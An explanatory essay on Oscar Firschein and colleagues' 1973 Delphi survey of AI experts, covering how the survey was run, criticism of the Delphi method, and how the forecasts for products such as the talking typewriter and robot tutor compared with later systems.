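# Oscar Firschein and the 1973 Delphi Forecast of AI's Effects on Society

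## What did Oscar Firschein work on, and what was AI like in 1973?

In 1973 Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the aerospace company Lockheed, with L. Stephen Coles and Jay M. Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, surveyed experts in artificial intelligence. They asked when a list of imagined machines would exist and whether using them would be good for society. The survey is worth revisiting mainly because it was among the first in which AI researchers both predicted when particular machines would exist and judged whether people should want them.

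Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) presented their results at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, but the paper never became famous. In 2016, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery listed only one citation of it. That list omitted at least one work that used the paper, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which took from it a readable version of a different poll that the British researcher Donald Michie had run among computer scientists in 1972.

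### Firschein's career

Firschein (1927–2025) came to AI through engineering. The son of a Brooklyn printer, he earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the City College of New York in 1948 and a master's in applied mathematics from the University of Pittsburgh in 1953. Early in his career, according to The Almanac's *Lasting Memories* (2025), he worked on a dam and a hospital for the Army Corps of Engineers and programmed one of the first modern computers for Republic Aviation. In the 1960s he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined Lockheed's Palo Alto Research Laboratory.

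His technical research there was in pattern recognition, which means getting a computer to assign a signal, such as a photograph or a spoken word, to the right category. He and Fischler also worked on the harder problem of describing pictures, where the computer has to state what a picture contains and how the parts relate. VisionBib, a bibliography of computer vision, lists several of their joint papers on this, along with one on analyzing industrial X-rays.

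He also worked on information systems and long-range forecasting, which was less usual for an engineer. He took part in Dialog, one of the first computer systems for searching library records, and headed a technology forecasting project for the San Francisco chapter of the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, part of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. By 1974 he was teaching classes on AI and its effects on society at San Jose State University. The 1973 survey was therefore close to his main work, and he brought to it some forecasting experience as well as technical knowledge.

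Firschein later moved to SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, where he worked in the Perception Group of its Artificial Intelligence Center, according to SRI Alumni's *AlumNews* (2025). His work there included a 1985 study of AI for NASA's planned space station. Both obituaries also credit him with influence on satellite image recognition, autonomous land vehicles and remotely piloted aircraft. Obituaries tend to overstate influence, and this claim is hard to check, but several of his publications are about navigating by images, which is the kind of work such vehicles need.

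Most of this later work belongs to a field called image understanding. A camera gives a computer a grid of brightness values, and image understanding means working out from that grid which objects are in the scene, where they are, and what has changed since the last picture. This is difficult because the same truck produces quite different numbers at noon and at dusk, from the side and from above, in the open and half behind a tree. Researchers had been working on the problem for about thirty years when Baker (1993), in *Building and Using Scene Representation in Image Understanding*, thought that vision might be the most challenging part of AI, harder than language or planning. Fischler, Firschein and colleagues (1989), in *The Vision Problem*, described two approaches. The first, "signals to symbols", works upward in stages, from raw measurements to edges and regions and finally to named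 objects. They called the alternative "monolithic computing" and thought that parallel computers, which carry out many calculations at once, had made it feasible.

In 1987 Fischler and Firschein published a textbook, *Intelligence: The Eye, the Brain, and the Computer*, which treats human and machine intelligence side by side and gives much of its space to vision. Firschein stated more clearly what he thought machines could not yet do in *Creating Benchmarking Problems in Machine Vision* (Firschein, Fischler and Kanade, 1993). He and his coauthors wanted tests that would measure progress directly, in terms that research sponsors could follow. A system would look at selected regions of an image and decide whether some item was present. The scoring would reward programs that set their own parameters and penalize those that needed tuning by hand, since hand-tuning can make a weak program look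 strong on one set of pictures. They also proposed a much harder test, Benchmark 2000, based on children's puzzles that ask what is wrong with a drawing, such as one with a defective object somewhere in the scene. They chose these puzzles, which many children solve easily, to show how far machine vision still had to go twenty years after the survey.

By November 1994, Firschein was managing the image understanding program at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was called DARPA from 1972 to 1993 and again from 1996. DARPA's *Image Understanding Workshop* (1978) describes the program as a planned five-year effort, but it was still running in 1996. Firschein appears as its manager at the Image Understanding Workshop (1994) in Monterey, where he chaired the opening session, on benchmarks. Thomas Strat held the post at the Image Understanding Workshop (1996) that February, so Firschein's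 term ended between the two workshops.

In October 1995, still with an ARPA affiliation, Firschein wrote an introduction to the program for an IEEE magazine and a longer article to accompany it. *Defense applications of image understanding* (Firschein, 1995) uses two cases, the analysis of intelligence imagery and the detection of targets from autonomous vehicles, to explain what has to be in place before such laboratory research can be put to use. Respondents to the 1973 survey had already been asked to make a similar distinction, by giving separate dates for a prototype and a usable product.

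### What machines could do

Firschein and colleagues began the summary of their 1973 paper by conceding that machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought. There were a few useful machines and a larger number of laboratory demonstrations, each good at one thing.

Factories already used robot arms such as the Unimate, which repeated a programmed sequence, such as spot welding, and could not see or otherwise detect that a part was out of place. Hitachi had built a machine that used a television camera to pick objects off a moving belt, and General Motors had shown a laboratory system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on a hub. Airport baggage handlers could route luggage by calling out flight numbers to a machine. A voice typewriter of the time could have reliably transcribed perhaps 50 to 100 words, if the speaker said them one at a time.

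Laboratory programs could identify the objects in a scene if they were flat-sided blocks piled on a table. Others could find a human face in a cluttered room and recognize a few particular faces, a problem Fischler had published on that January. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could interpret fairly complex English sentences, but only ones about a simulated robot and its surroundings. Robots could take apart and rebuild towers of blocks, thread bolts and assemble toys.

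AI had its best results in games, where programs could be rated against human players. One checkers program had reached master level. The better chess programs played in class B, which is 1600 to 1799 points in the American rating system. That is the level of a respectable club player, while a master needs 2200. Go programs could barely play. Programmers had built each of these systems separately, by studying how people play one game and writing that knowledge in by hand, so the checkers program contained nothing that would help it play chess.

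Firschein and his three coauthors acknowledged what AI still lacked, putting first the ability to find a good way of representing a problem. A programmer could choose a representation that made a puzzle easy for the computer, but nobody knew how to get the computer to choose one. For language, they gave the example of a car that runs over a toy in a driveway. Someone then says that "it" was your fault, that "it" shouldn't have been there, and that "it" was nicked and had to be repaved. A listener knows at once that "it" means the accident, then the toy, then the driveway, but a program would need a large store of knowledge about cars, toys and paving to work that out. In deduction, programs that proved theorems took longer the more facts they had, because they could not distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

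### Who paid, and what Lighthill attacked

Much of the money for AI research in the United States came from the military. *Artificial Intelligence—Research and Applications* (Nilsson, Brain and colleagues, 1974), a report to DARPA, describes AI research at the Stanford Research Institute from October 1972 to March 1974. Tenenbaum co-wrote it, so at least one of the four people who ran the survey was working on a DARPA contract at the time and had some interest in AI looking promising. This is only a weak reason for caution, because the forecast dates came from the experts who answered the survey.

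Historians disagree about how bad this period was for AI. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of shrinking funds and low expectations, to about 1973, when DARPA cut its spending on AI. By then the Mansfield Amendment required the agency to favor research with a military mission over basic research. But Nils Nilsson, who led the SRI project and later wrote a history of the field, held that the promise of applications had sustained overall funding, and he called the decade from about 1975 a boom. Muehlhauser reviewed several such histories and found that they agreed more about the field's mood than about its funding. In these accounts, most of the field had realized by about the middle of the 1970s, and perhaps earlier, how hard it would be to match general human intelligence, and had become wary of promising it. If so, the experts answered the survey at a time when they were becoming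 more cautious.

AI suffered a clearer setback in Britain. The Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill accepted the work of engineers who built automatic machines for specific jobs and of scientists who used computers to model the brain. But he attacked the idea that a single science of machine intelligence joined the two, with the general-purpose robot as its showpiece. He thought work on such robots had produced little and had no good prospect of producing more.

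Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps. If there are ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten billion of ten. A method that succeeds on a table with a few blocks can therefore fail completely in an ordinary room, and a faster computer can search only a step or two further. Lighthill argued that programs did well where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, which made most of the search unnecessary. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two British universities.

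Firschein and his coauthors accepted much of this criticism. They remarked that theorem provers slow down as they acquire more facts, which is Lighthill's point in another form, and that vision programs had too many possible interpretations to consider for each part of a picture. They had also sought out critics of AI, one of whom compared its researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. Lighthill took the difficulties as grounds for doubting the enterprise, but Firschein and his coauthors treated them as open problems and went on to ask for forecasts of when advances in AI would arrive.

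### The social question, and the Delphi method

Other AI researchers were also asking about social effects, but with less conviction. In June 1972 Michie brought a small group, including John McCarthy of Stanford, to a villa on Lake Como to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives. The participants listed quite specific dangers, including new tools for "political megalomaniacs" and the loss of freedom as decisions pass from people to machines. McCarthy still held that it was "too early to speculate", and the group committed to no further work. Powell calls this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to fear of losing research funds. The list of dangers shows that the group was able to speculate, but the motive is harder to establish, since a person can sincerely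 name a risk and still think it too distant to act on.

Firschein and colleagues wrote that as computer applications grew more sophisticated and influential, it became more important to understand both what the machines could do and how they would affect society. They presented their survey at a conference that devoted three sessions to AI's funding, applications and impact, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973).

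Michie had tried a questionnaire at Lake Como, giving each participant one copy for the first day and another for the last, with discussion in between. This is a natural way to find out whether discussion changes people's minds, but it doesn't show why. In a small group, a famous or stubborn person can sway the others, and a junior person may not want to contradict a senior colleague aloud.

A Delphi survey lets experts exchange views without meeting. They answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organizers then send them a summary of the answers, typically the median (the middle answer) and some measure of the spread. Each expert may revise his or her answer, or keep it and explain why. The organizers repeat this for a few rounds, whereas an ordinary poll has only one.

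The Delphi method, named after the Greek oracle, came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. In an experiment in the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but they were much closer together by the last round. Dalkey and Helmer could not publish the experiment until 1963. In 1964, Helmer and Theodore Gordon used the method to make long-range forecasts on subjects including automation.

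Experts' estimates can converge under the Delphi method without becoming more accurate. An expert who sees that colleagues disagree may change their estimate because the colleagues know something, or merely because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out, and the final median looks the same in both cases. Nobody could ever check the estimates about the bombs, but people can check a forecast about machines by waiting to see whether the machines appear.

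## How was the 1973 survey carried out?

The survey began as a joint project of the San Francisco Bay Area chapters of three professional groups: the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI (SIGART), the World Future Society, and the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Coles announced it in October 1972, ten months before the conference, in the first issue he edited of the SIGART Newsletter (1972). The chapters had agreed to write a "Delphi-type questionnaire" to find out how probable particular technical achievements were and how they would affect society. The SIGART and IEEE chapters had already held three joint meetings between September 1971 and January 1972, including one on the future of computer-aided teaching.

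At this stage, Coles did the recruiting. He used the newsletter of SIGART, which had 1,577 members, to invite anyone interested to help design the questionnaire. Firschein ran the forecasting project of the IEEE chapter, which he and Fischler had both chaired. The four later wrote about the work as a joint effort, so it is hard to tell who drafted the questions or tallied the answers.

Coles took a side in debates about AI and the social impact of computers. In the same issue he reviewed *What Computers Can't Do*, an attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and found several fallacies in it. He also wrote to *Science* to criticize an article on the social impact of computers by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Weizenbaum told him that the article had drawn more than 250 letters, only three or four of them from computer scientists. Coles called this disappointing, and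 in the December SIGART Newsletter he asked readers to join a serious discussion of the "social implications of our own field".

He had considered sending the questionnaire around the country through the newsletter or the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, and had promised more news in later issues, but he didn't mention it in his December editorial. The October invitation had probably brought in few helpers by then, because the issue was so slow in the mail that SIGART's chairman was still waiting for it on December 7. Manuscripts for the conference were due on February 15, 1973, and final versions on June 15. Authors who kept to that schedule had four and a half months between the announcement and the first deadline, which is not long for a survey with several rounds.

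### The list of products

Firschein and colleagues carried out the study in two parts. They first identified the areas of AI and the products that progress in those areas might lead to, then asked experts to judge the products. Their overview of current research covered perception, language, robots and game playing. To draw up the list of products, they alternated between considering what machines could do and what someone might build with those abilities, revising the list until they were satisfied. The final list had 21 products.

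Asking about products made the questions easier to answer. An expert asked when machines will understand speech must first decide what counts as understanding. A typewriter that takes dictation is easier to picture. It also has likely buyers and might replace some people's work, so the survey could use the same item for both the forecast and the social judgement.

The drawback is that a product usually needs several advances at once. An expert who gives a late date for the talking typewriter may doubt that machines will be able to separate the words in continuous speech, or may expect that they will but think the computer will cost too much. Asking for two dates helps a little, since a long gap between the prototype and commercial dates suggests that the expert was worried about cost or reliability.

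Nine of the 21 give an idea of what the authors had in mind:

| Product | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as fast as people talk, with an error rate as good as a human typist's |
| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions about goods, look up catalog entries and make up orders |
| Automatic identification system | Recognize individuals by voice, fingerprints or face |
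| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose illness from biological tests and patients' answers |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products in many kinds of factory, using vision and manipulation |
| Robot tutor | Teach through complex interaction, near the level of a human teacher |
| Universal game player | Play games such as chess, Go, bridge and Monopoly, at any level from novice to master |
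| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming information, connect facts and draw inferences |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs while keeping the body in balance |

The authors also took the list to a role-play workshop at the IEEE chapter. Participants acted as consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, which had spent heavily on hiring some of the best people in AI and now had to choose what to make first. They considered whether each product was feasible, what the problems were, how the company might market it and how it would affect society. They agreed that thirteen products were feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years. These were the nine above, an automated inquiry system, a weather analysis system, a model of a patient's body for monitoring its functions, and a "machine-animal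 symbiont", in which an animal's brain and visual system would assist a machine.

This scenario was biased toward optimism. The imaginary company had already spent its money and had to sell something, so the exercise required a consultant to believe that at least one product would work. But the dates came from the authors' separate survey of their expert panel.

### The panel and its three rounds

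Before approaching the panel, the authors tested a draft of the questionnaire on experts at the Stanford Research Institute and on Delphi specialists at two nearby organizations, the Institute for the Future and Pacific House Associates. These testers suggested several changes to the questions and products.

Forty-one AI experts took part. They included members of the international council behind the conference where the authors presented the results, so at least some of the panel were prominent in the field. Their summary of the study does not include the number of people they invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated. The rate matters because experts who thought the exercise foolish would have been the most likely to decline.

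The survey had three rounds, and an expert needed about five hours to complete them all. If everyone finished, the panel did roughly 200 hours of unpaid work.

For the talking typewriter, for example, panel members had to estimate a prototype date, when a first version would work, and a commercial date, when the machine would be on sale or in ordinary use. They also had to judge how possible and how desirable each of its applications and wider implications was. The applications included office dictation and the transcription of court proceedings and meetings, and the implications included secretaries losing their jobs or finding them much changed. The two judgments could differ, since an expert could think it very likely that secretaries would lose their jobs and also think it a bad thing.

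Between rounds, Firschein and his coauthors sent the group's response back to every member, so an expert who had predicted the prototype for 1995 might learn that the group expected it in the mid-1980s. They did not specify whether this response included the spread of answers as well as the median. An expert who sees only a median of 1985 can't tell whether everyone said 1985 or whether half the panel said 1978 and the other half 2000, and would have more reason to change their answer if everyone had agreed.

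The authors found that they learned most when they could interview experts after a round. In conversation, the experts offered comments and analyses that they would not have written on a form.

Firschein and his co-authors acknowledged problems with the survey. Some experts disagreed with part or all of the Delphi approach but did not think it worth the effort to propose a better questionnaire, so they stayed on and answered half-heartedly. The experts also had to rate their own expertise, and most ratings fell around "moderately expert". The authors suspected that real experts had underrated themselves and novices had overrated themselves. If so, weighting the answers by self-rating would have given the best-informed people too little influence. The authors tried to calibrate the answers with a technique developed by Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, but they did not believe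 there was a valid way to overcome the problem.

The authors also had to define several of the products more precisely as the study went on. This was sensible, but if they changed a definition between rounds, some experts may have changed their dates in response to the new definition. Their answers would look the same as those of experts whom the group had persuaded.

### Criticism of the design, and of Delphi

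The most thorough attack on Delphi came from RAND, where the method had started. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared the usual form of Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people, and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman had examined about 150 Delphi studies and wanted companies and government to stop using the method until experiments showed that it worked. Sackman was criticizing Delphi in general, but most of the criticisms can be checked against the AI survey.

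Sackman objected first to how Delphi studies chose and used experts. He said that organizers picked them in ways nobody else could repeat, and that considerable evidence showed experts' answers were in many cases indistinguishable from laymen's. The complaint about selection seems fair for the AI survey. If the 41 panelists had been a random sample of AI researchers, a standard calculation would put the whole field's median between the 14th and 28th answers, in order of date, with at least 95 percent confidence. But the calculation does not apply, because the authors chose the panel and the answers were no longer independent after the first round, so the answers are evidence only of what these 41 people thought.

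The second complaint is weaker when applied to the predicted dates. AI researchers knew why continuous speech was hard for a computer, which most laymen did not. But their careers and grants depended on progress, and people who choose a field tend to be hopeful about it, so their predictions may have been less accurate than outsiders' despite their greater knowledge. They had no obvious advantage in judging desirability. A specialist in theorem proving knows no more than anyone else about whether it would be good for talking typewriters to replace secretaries, and knows much less than a secretary about what the job involves.

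The choice of products limited the panel, and more rounds could not have corrected this. Most of the nine machines in the table do something that people already did for a living, such as typing, teaching or diagnosing. Engineers naturally think up products this way, but it leaves out uses of AI that do not correspond to an existing job. The panel gave no dates for uses the authors had not thought of, and its answers could not show how important those omissions were.

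Sackman also complained that vague questions produced ambiguous results. Two experts who gave the same date for a product may have been forecasting different machines. The talking typewriter is among the better-defined products, because one can count a typist's errors, but an expert would still have to guess whether it had to handle strangers' voices or two lawyers talking at once. The robot tutor is much less clearly defined, since "near the level" of a human teacher could be read in many ways. The authors expected the universal game player to be a machine that people could teach a new game as they would teach a human opponent. A program that played nine games at master level but couldn't learn a tenth might satisfy one expert and not another.

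Coles had printed a much stricter forecast than the survey's in the October SIGART Newsletter. In 1968, John McCarthy, Seymour Papert and Donald Michie had bet the Scottish chess master David Levy that a computer program would beat him before August 1978. The result would leave very little to argue about, but that precision required a narrow question. A program that beat Levy would prove little about dictation or medicine, and the bet did not address whether such a program was desirable.

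Sackman's harshest charge was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Defenders of the method, including Dalkey in 1969, argued that its anonymity, statistical summaries and repeated rounds made the agreement genuine. Anonymity keeps a famous colleague from swaying the others, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to agree with the majority, because the feedback shows everyone where the majority stands.

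Half-hearted experts make this worse. Someone who resents the third hour of a questionnaire can finish quickly by moving to the group's answer, which adds to the agreement without adding knowledge. Sackman asked whether organizers should publish the first-round answers with their full spread, so that readers could see how much agreement existed before the feedback. In their 1974 summary of the AI survey, the authors gave one approximate prototype date for each product and no spread.

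Eisbernd, an Air Force major who wrote a research study on Delphi in the 1970s, was less hostile and thought that it made experts' intuitive judgements more useful. Eisbernd believed intuition suits questions with a large element of opinion, such as value judgements and some kinds of forecasting, and the AI survey asked both kinds. The argument is a good one for the dates, because in 1973 nobody had a series of past measurements from which to calculate when a robot would teach like a human teacher. It also has some force for the desirability questions, which have no correct answer. But it doesn't settle whose intuitions to collect, and a panel of only AI researchers is hard to justify for value judgements.

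Sackman admitted that the critique did not cover all the applications of Delphi, and that it suggested but did not prove that most of their results were unreliable. It also did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods, so it could not show that planners would do better with one of them. Sackman recommended working with social scientists trained in questionnaire design. They could have improved the AI survey's wording and choice of panel, but they would have known no more than the panel about when the machines would arrive.

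Sackman conceded that Delphi might be useful for exploring a problem informally, and the organizers of the AI survey thought they had benefited in this way. Writing the questionnaire had forced them to work through the field area by area and face many of its basic problems, mostly before any expert replied.

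## What did the experts predict, and were they right?

The panel expected working prototypes of all nine machines described above within about a dozen years. It expected the automatic identification system first, in the late 1970s, and the talking typewriter and artificial organs last, in the mid-1980s. Firschein and colleagues left the commercial dates out of their 1974 summary. They gave the prototype dates in round terms such as "about 1980", so an error of two or three years means little.

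For scoring, "late 1970s" means 1978, "early 1980s" means 1982 and "mid-1980s" means 1985. A product's arrival date is the year someone first publicly showed a system that fits its description, whether or not anyone could buy it. The descriptions are loose, so each product gets two dates. The looser date is for the first machine that did the job in one narrow setting, or did one of several jobs listed. The stricter date is for the first machine that met roughly the whole description. These dates are judgements, and a different scorer could move several of them by a few years. An asterisk marks the products that arrived roughly on time by the looser date but decades late by the stricter one.

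| Product | Prototype forecast | Looser reading | Stricter reading | Years late (looser; stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system* | Late 1970s | 1982, fingerprints | 2014, faces | 4; 36 |
| Voice-response order taker | About 1980 | 1996, share prices by telephone | 2015, shopping by smart speaker | 16; 35 |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | 2018, one eye disease | 2025, many diseases | 38; 45 |
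| Industrial robot* | About 1980 | 1979, picking up castings by sight | Single tasks only in 2025 | 1 early; at least 45 |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | 2017, chess, shogi and Go | 2025, new games from written rules | 37; 45 |
| Automated intelligence system | Early 1980s | 1993, suspicious cash transactions | 2025, general research | 11; 43 |
| Robot tutor* | Early 1980s | 1985, one programming language | 2023, conversation about physics | 3; 41 |
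| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | 1997, dictation by one trained user | 2016, conversation between strangers | 12; 31 |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs* | Mid-1980s | 1982, heart | No lasting replacement for livers or lungs | 3 early; at least 41 |

On the looser reading, the median error is 11 years, and four of the nine forecasts fall within five years. The stricter reading raises the median error to just over 40 years, and even the best forecast missed by 31. Firschein and his coauthors wrote that people's tendency to expect too much of the near future and too little of the distant one was a persistent problem in their work, but knowing about it does not seem to have helped the panel much.

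The panel also got the order wrong. It predicted the universal game player about five years before the talking typewriter, but on either reading the typewriter came first. The panel's dates for all nine machines span only about seven years, though, so it was making only a weak claim about their order.

### Four of the machines

The experts gave the identification system the earliest date, and they were nearly right for fingerprints. A computer can reduce a print to the positions and directions of the points where ridges end or split, then compare these with the prints on file. Inked prints are flat, and police take them in a standard way, which removes most of the variation that makes photographs hard to match. Japan's National Police Agency had such a system from NEC in 1982, though human examiners still confirmed the matches. The FBI had tested a machine for reading prints in the early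 1970s, so a date before 1982 is defensible.

Computers took much longer to recognize faces, because the same face changes with light, angle and age. In 2014 Taigman and colleagues at Facebook reported in *DeepFace* that their program could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 97.35 percent of the time, compared with about 97.5 percent for people. Picking one person out of millions is harder, but by 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was finding that the best programs failed in only about 0.2 percent of searches through 26.6 million photographs. The 1973 forecasts were therefore good only if the experts had fingerprints in mind rather than faces.

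The panel gave the talking typewriter one of the latest dates in its forecast, and something like it existed in the mid-1980s. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had a dictation system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words in 1984 and later raised it to 20,000, but the speaker had to pause after every word. Firschein and his coauthors had thought that a computer could not divide speech into words unless it knew the structure of the language and often the meaning. Jelinek's group made considerable progress without using meaning. Their program looked for the sequence of words that was most probable given the sound. To do this, it multiplied an estimate of how likely those words were to produce that sound by an estimate of how likely people were to use those words in that order. It could learn both estimates from examples.

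Dragon's NaturallySpeaking brought continuous dictation to ordinary computers in 1997. Users had to train it on their voices first, and it made more mistakes than a good typist. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft compared their system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. On calls between strangers, the system got 5.8 percent of the words wrong and the professionals got 5.9 percent wrong. Researchers at IBM then measured careful transcribers at 5.1 percent and argued that machines had not caught up. Microsoft reached 5.1 percent in 2017, so the dispute changes the date when machines matched transcribers by only a year.

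The forecast of a universal game player was much further off. Programmers built master-level programs for one game after another, but the forecast was for a machine that could learn a new game as a person does. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, was for a long time the closest to this. Given only the rules, it learned by playing against itself and beat the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game, and AlphaZero could not handle bridge, in which some cards are hidden.

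Teaching a machine a game in words came later still. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules into a working program, which a search method then used to look ahead. In nine of ten games, some of them new, this system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of that year, which chose its own moves. The system fits the "taught" part of the 1973 description well, but the result does not establish master-level play because the opponent was another machine.

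The chess bet with David Levy was settled more clearly. Levy won it in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7. He lost to another program, Deep Thought, in 1989, so McCarthy, Papert and Michie had been about eleven years too early, even though their prediction concerned only one game and one opponent.

The panel's forecast of industrial robots looks like its best. In 1979 General Motors researchers described Consight, a system that found parts on a moving belt and guided a robot arm to pick them up. It shone a line of light across the belt from an angle. A passing part shifted the line according to the part's height, so the camera could trace its outline regardless of its color or any dirt on the belt.

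That success deserves only modest credit, because Hitachi's camera-guided machine was already doing much the same when the forecast was published. The harder part of the description was a robot that could inspect and assemble in many kinds of factory. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, which was useful work but only one task at one station.

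### The other five

The robot tutor is the most surprising of the predictions that nearly came true. Anderson, Boyle and Reiser's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (1985) described a program that taught the programming language LISP by comparing each step a student took with a model of how good and bad programmers work. Students took about 15 hours to cover the material with the program, 11 with a human tutor and more than 26 on their own. That result is "near the level" of a human teacher, but only in a subject where a computer can check every line. Kestin and colleagues' *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reported a 2023 experiment in which Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a conversational AI tutor as from a well-taught class. The 1973 description also mentioned reading the student's bodily signals, which neither tutor did.

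Medical diagnosis by computer took longer than the panel expected. In 1973, programs already interpreted electrocardiograms and suggested diagnoses from symptoms that a doctor typed in, and the panel thought a program that took its data directly from patients was about seven years off. In 2018, American regulators authorized the first system to make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation, for eye damage caused by diabetes. Saab and colleagues at Google, in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), tested a system that questioned patients by text and asked for skin photographs, electrocardiograms and laboratory results. Specialists rated it above primary care doctors on most measures. The patients were actors, so the system is a prototype in the survey's sense, and the test provides little evidence about ordinary use.

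A US Treasury program is a fair early match for the automated intelligence system. From 1993 it took in some 200,000 reports of large cash transactions a week, linked those that seemed to concern the same people, and flagged possible money laundering, but it could do nothing else. The general version, which gathers its own material on any subject and draws conclusions from it, came with the research tools that OpenAI released in 2025. The order taker arrived in stages. Customers of the broker Charles Schwab could ask a computer for share prices by telephone in 1996, but everyday shopping by voice came only with Amazon's smart speaker.

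The artificial heart came earlier than the panel predicted. In December 1982, surgeons in Utah gave Barney Clark a Jarvik-7, and he lived for 112 days, connected to a large air compressor. Staff adjusted the pump, so it was "computer-controlled" only in a loose sense. The panel had also been asked about artificial livers and lungs.

### Software, hardware and products on sale

Only two of the nine products, the industrial robot and the artificial organs, are mainly physical machines. On the looser reading, they are the only ones that arrived earlier than the panel predicted, while the seven that depend mainly on software were between 3 and 38 years late. On the stricter reading, the two physical products are still unfinished, while all seven software products exist in some form. Engineers could build a robot or a heart for a restricted purpose with 1970s methods, but extending either to meet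 the full description has been slow. Software development produced few results for decades, then several products met their descriptions within a few years of each other as the same kind of language model became good enough for all of them. With only two physical products, this comparison can't support a general rule.

The IEEE workshop had expected all nine products to be available by about 1988, which gives a rough test of the commercial forecasts. By then, fingerprint systems and robots with simple vision were on sale. The other seven products were still in laboratories or trials, or did not exist.

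The delay between prototype and product has varied widely. Continuous dictation products went on sale more than a decade after IBM built its laboratory system. American regulators approved a descendant of the Jarvik-7 in 2004, 22 years after Clark's operation, but only for patients waiting for a transplant. OpenAI released its research tools to paying customers as soon as it announced them. Proving a machine safe takes years when it can kill someone, and a panel of AI experts had no special knowledge of how long regulators would need.

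### Michie's poll on human-level AI

The 1973 paper also reprinted, on page 116, the results of a poll on when machines would match an adult human across intellectual tasks generally. Michie (1973) had published them in *Nature* that February, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Little else is known about how it was done. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll or only reported it.

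Sixty-three people answered the question about dates:

| Time until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The 17 people who chose 20 years or less were wrong, since nothing of the kind existed in 1992. The 26 who chose more than 50 years were right that 2022 was too soon.

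Respondents were also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Some may have expected this benefit while still seeing a substantial risk of takeover.

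These answers are far more cautious than the Delphi panel's. It is odd for a field to expect a machine that teaches nearly as well as a person by the early 1980s but human-level AI only around 2022, because good teaching draws on so many human abilities. The two groups were different, though they may have overlapped, and the Delphi panel saw its collective answer between rounds, but the difference in the questions probably mattered more. When asked about a product, experts can imagine a version that could be built soon, while the term "human-level" makes them think of everything that machines cannot do.

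### How one poll became two

The reprint later caused a mistake in a dataset of published predictions of human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, compiled the dataset and listed both Michie's poll and a survey under the names of Firschein and Coles. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that the second entry was an accidental duplicate. The 1973 paper mentions Michie's poll, and its table appears to contain the same data as the chart in Michie's article.

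The duplicate was a small part of the dataset, but the dataset had few early predictions. Apart from Michie's poll, it seemed to hold twelve from before 1980, and without the duplicate it held eleven. Anyone studying early opinion would have seen two expert surveys from the same year in close agreement, when there had been only one. The error also credited Firschein and Coles with a forecast of human-level AI that came from other people's answers.

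The 1973 forecast bears on a larger argument about whether AI researchers have always been too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions in 2012, found that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past failed predictions. AI Impacts later reported an error in the comparison of experts with non-experts. It also pointed out that Michie's 63 respondents outnumbered all the predictions in the MIRI dataset until a survey in 2005, and that most of them had not said "twenty years". People who speak publicly about AI tend to be more hopeful than those who answer a poll.

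This is a good argument about human-level AI, but it doesn't show that the researchers of 1973 avoided optimism in general. At about the same time, the Delphi panel predicted when particular machines would arrive, and most of its dates were much too early.

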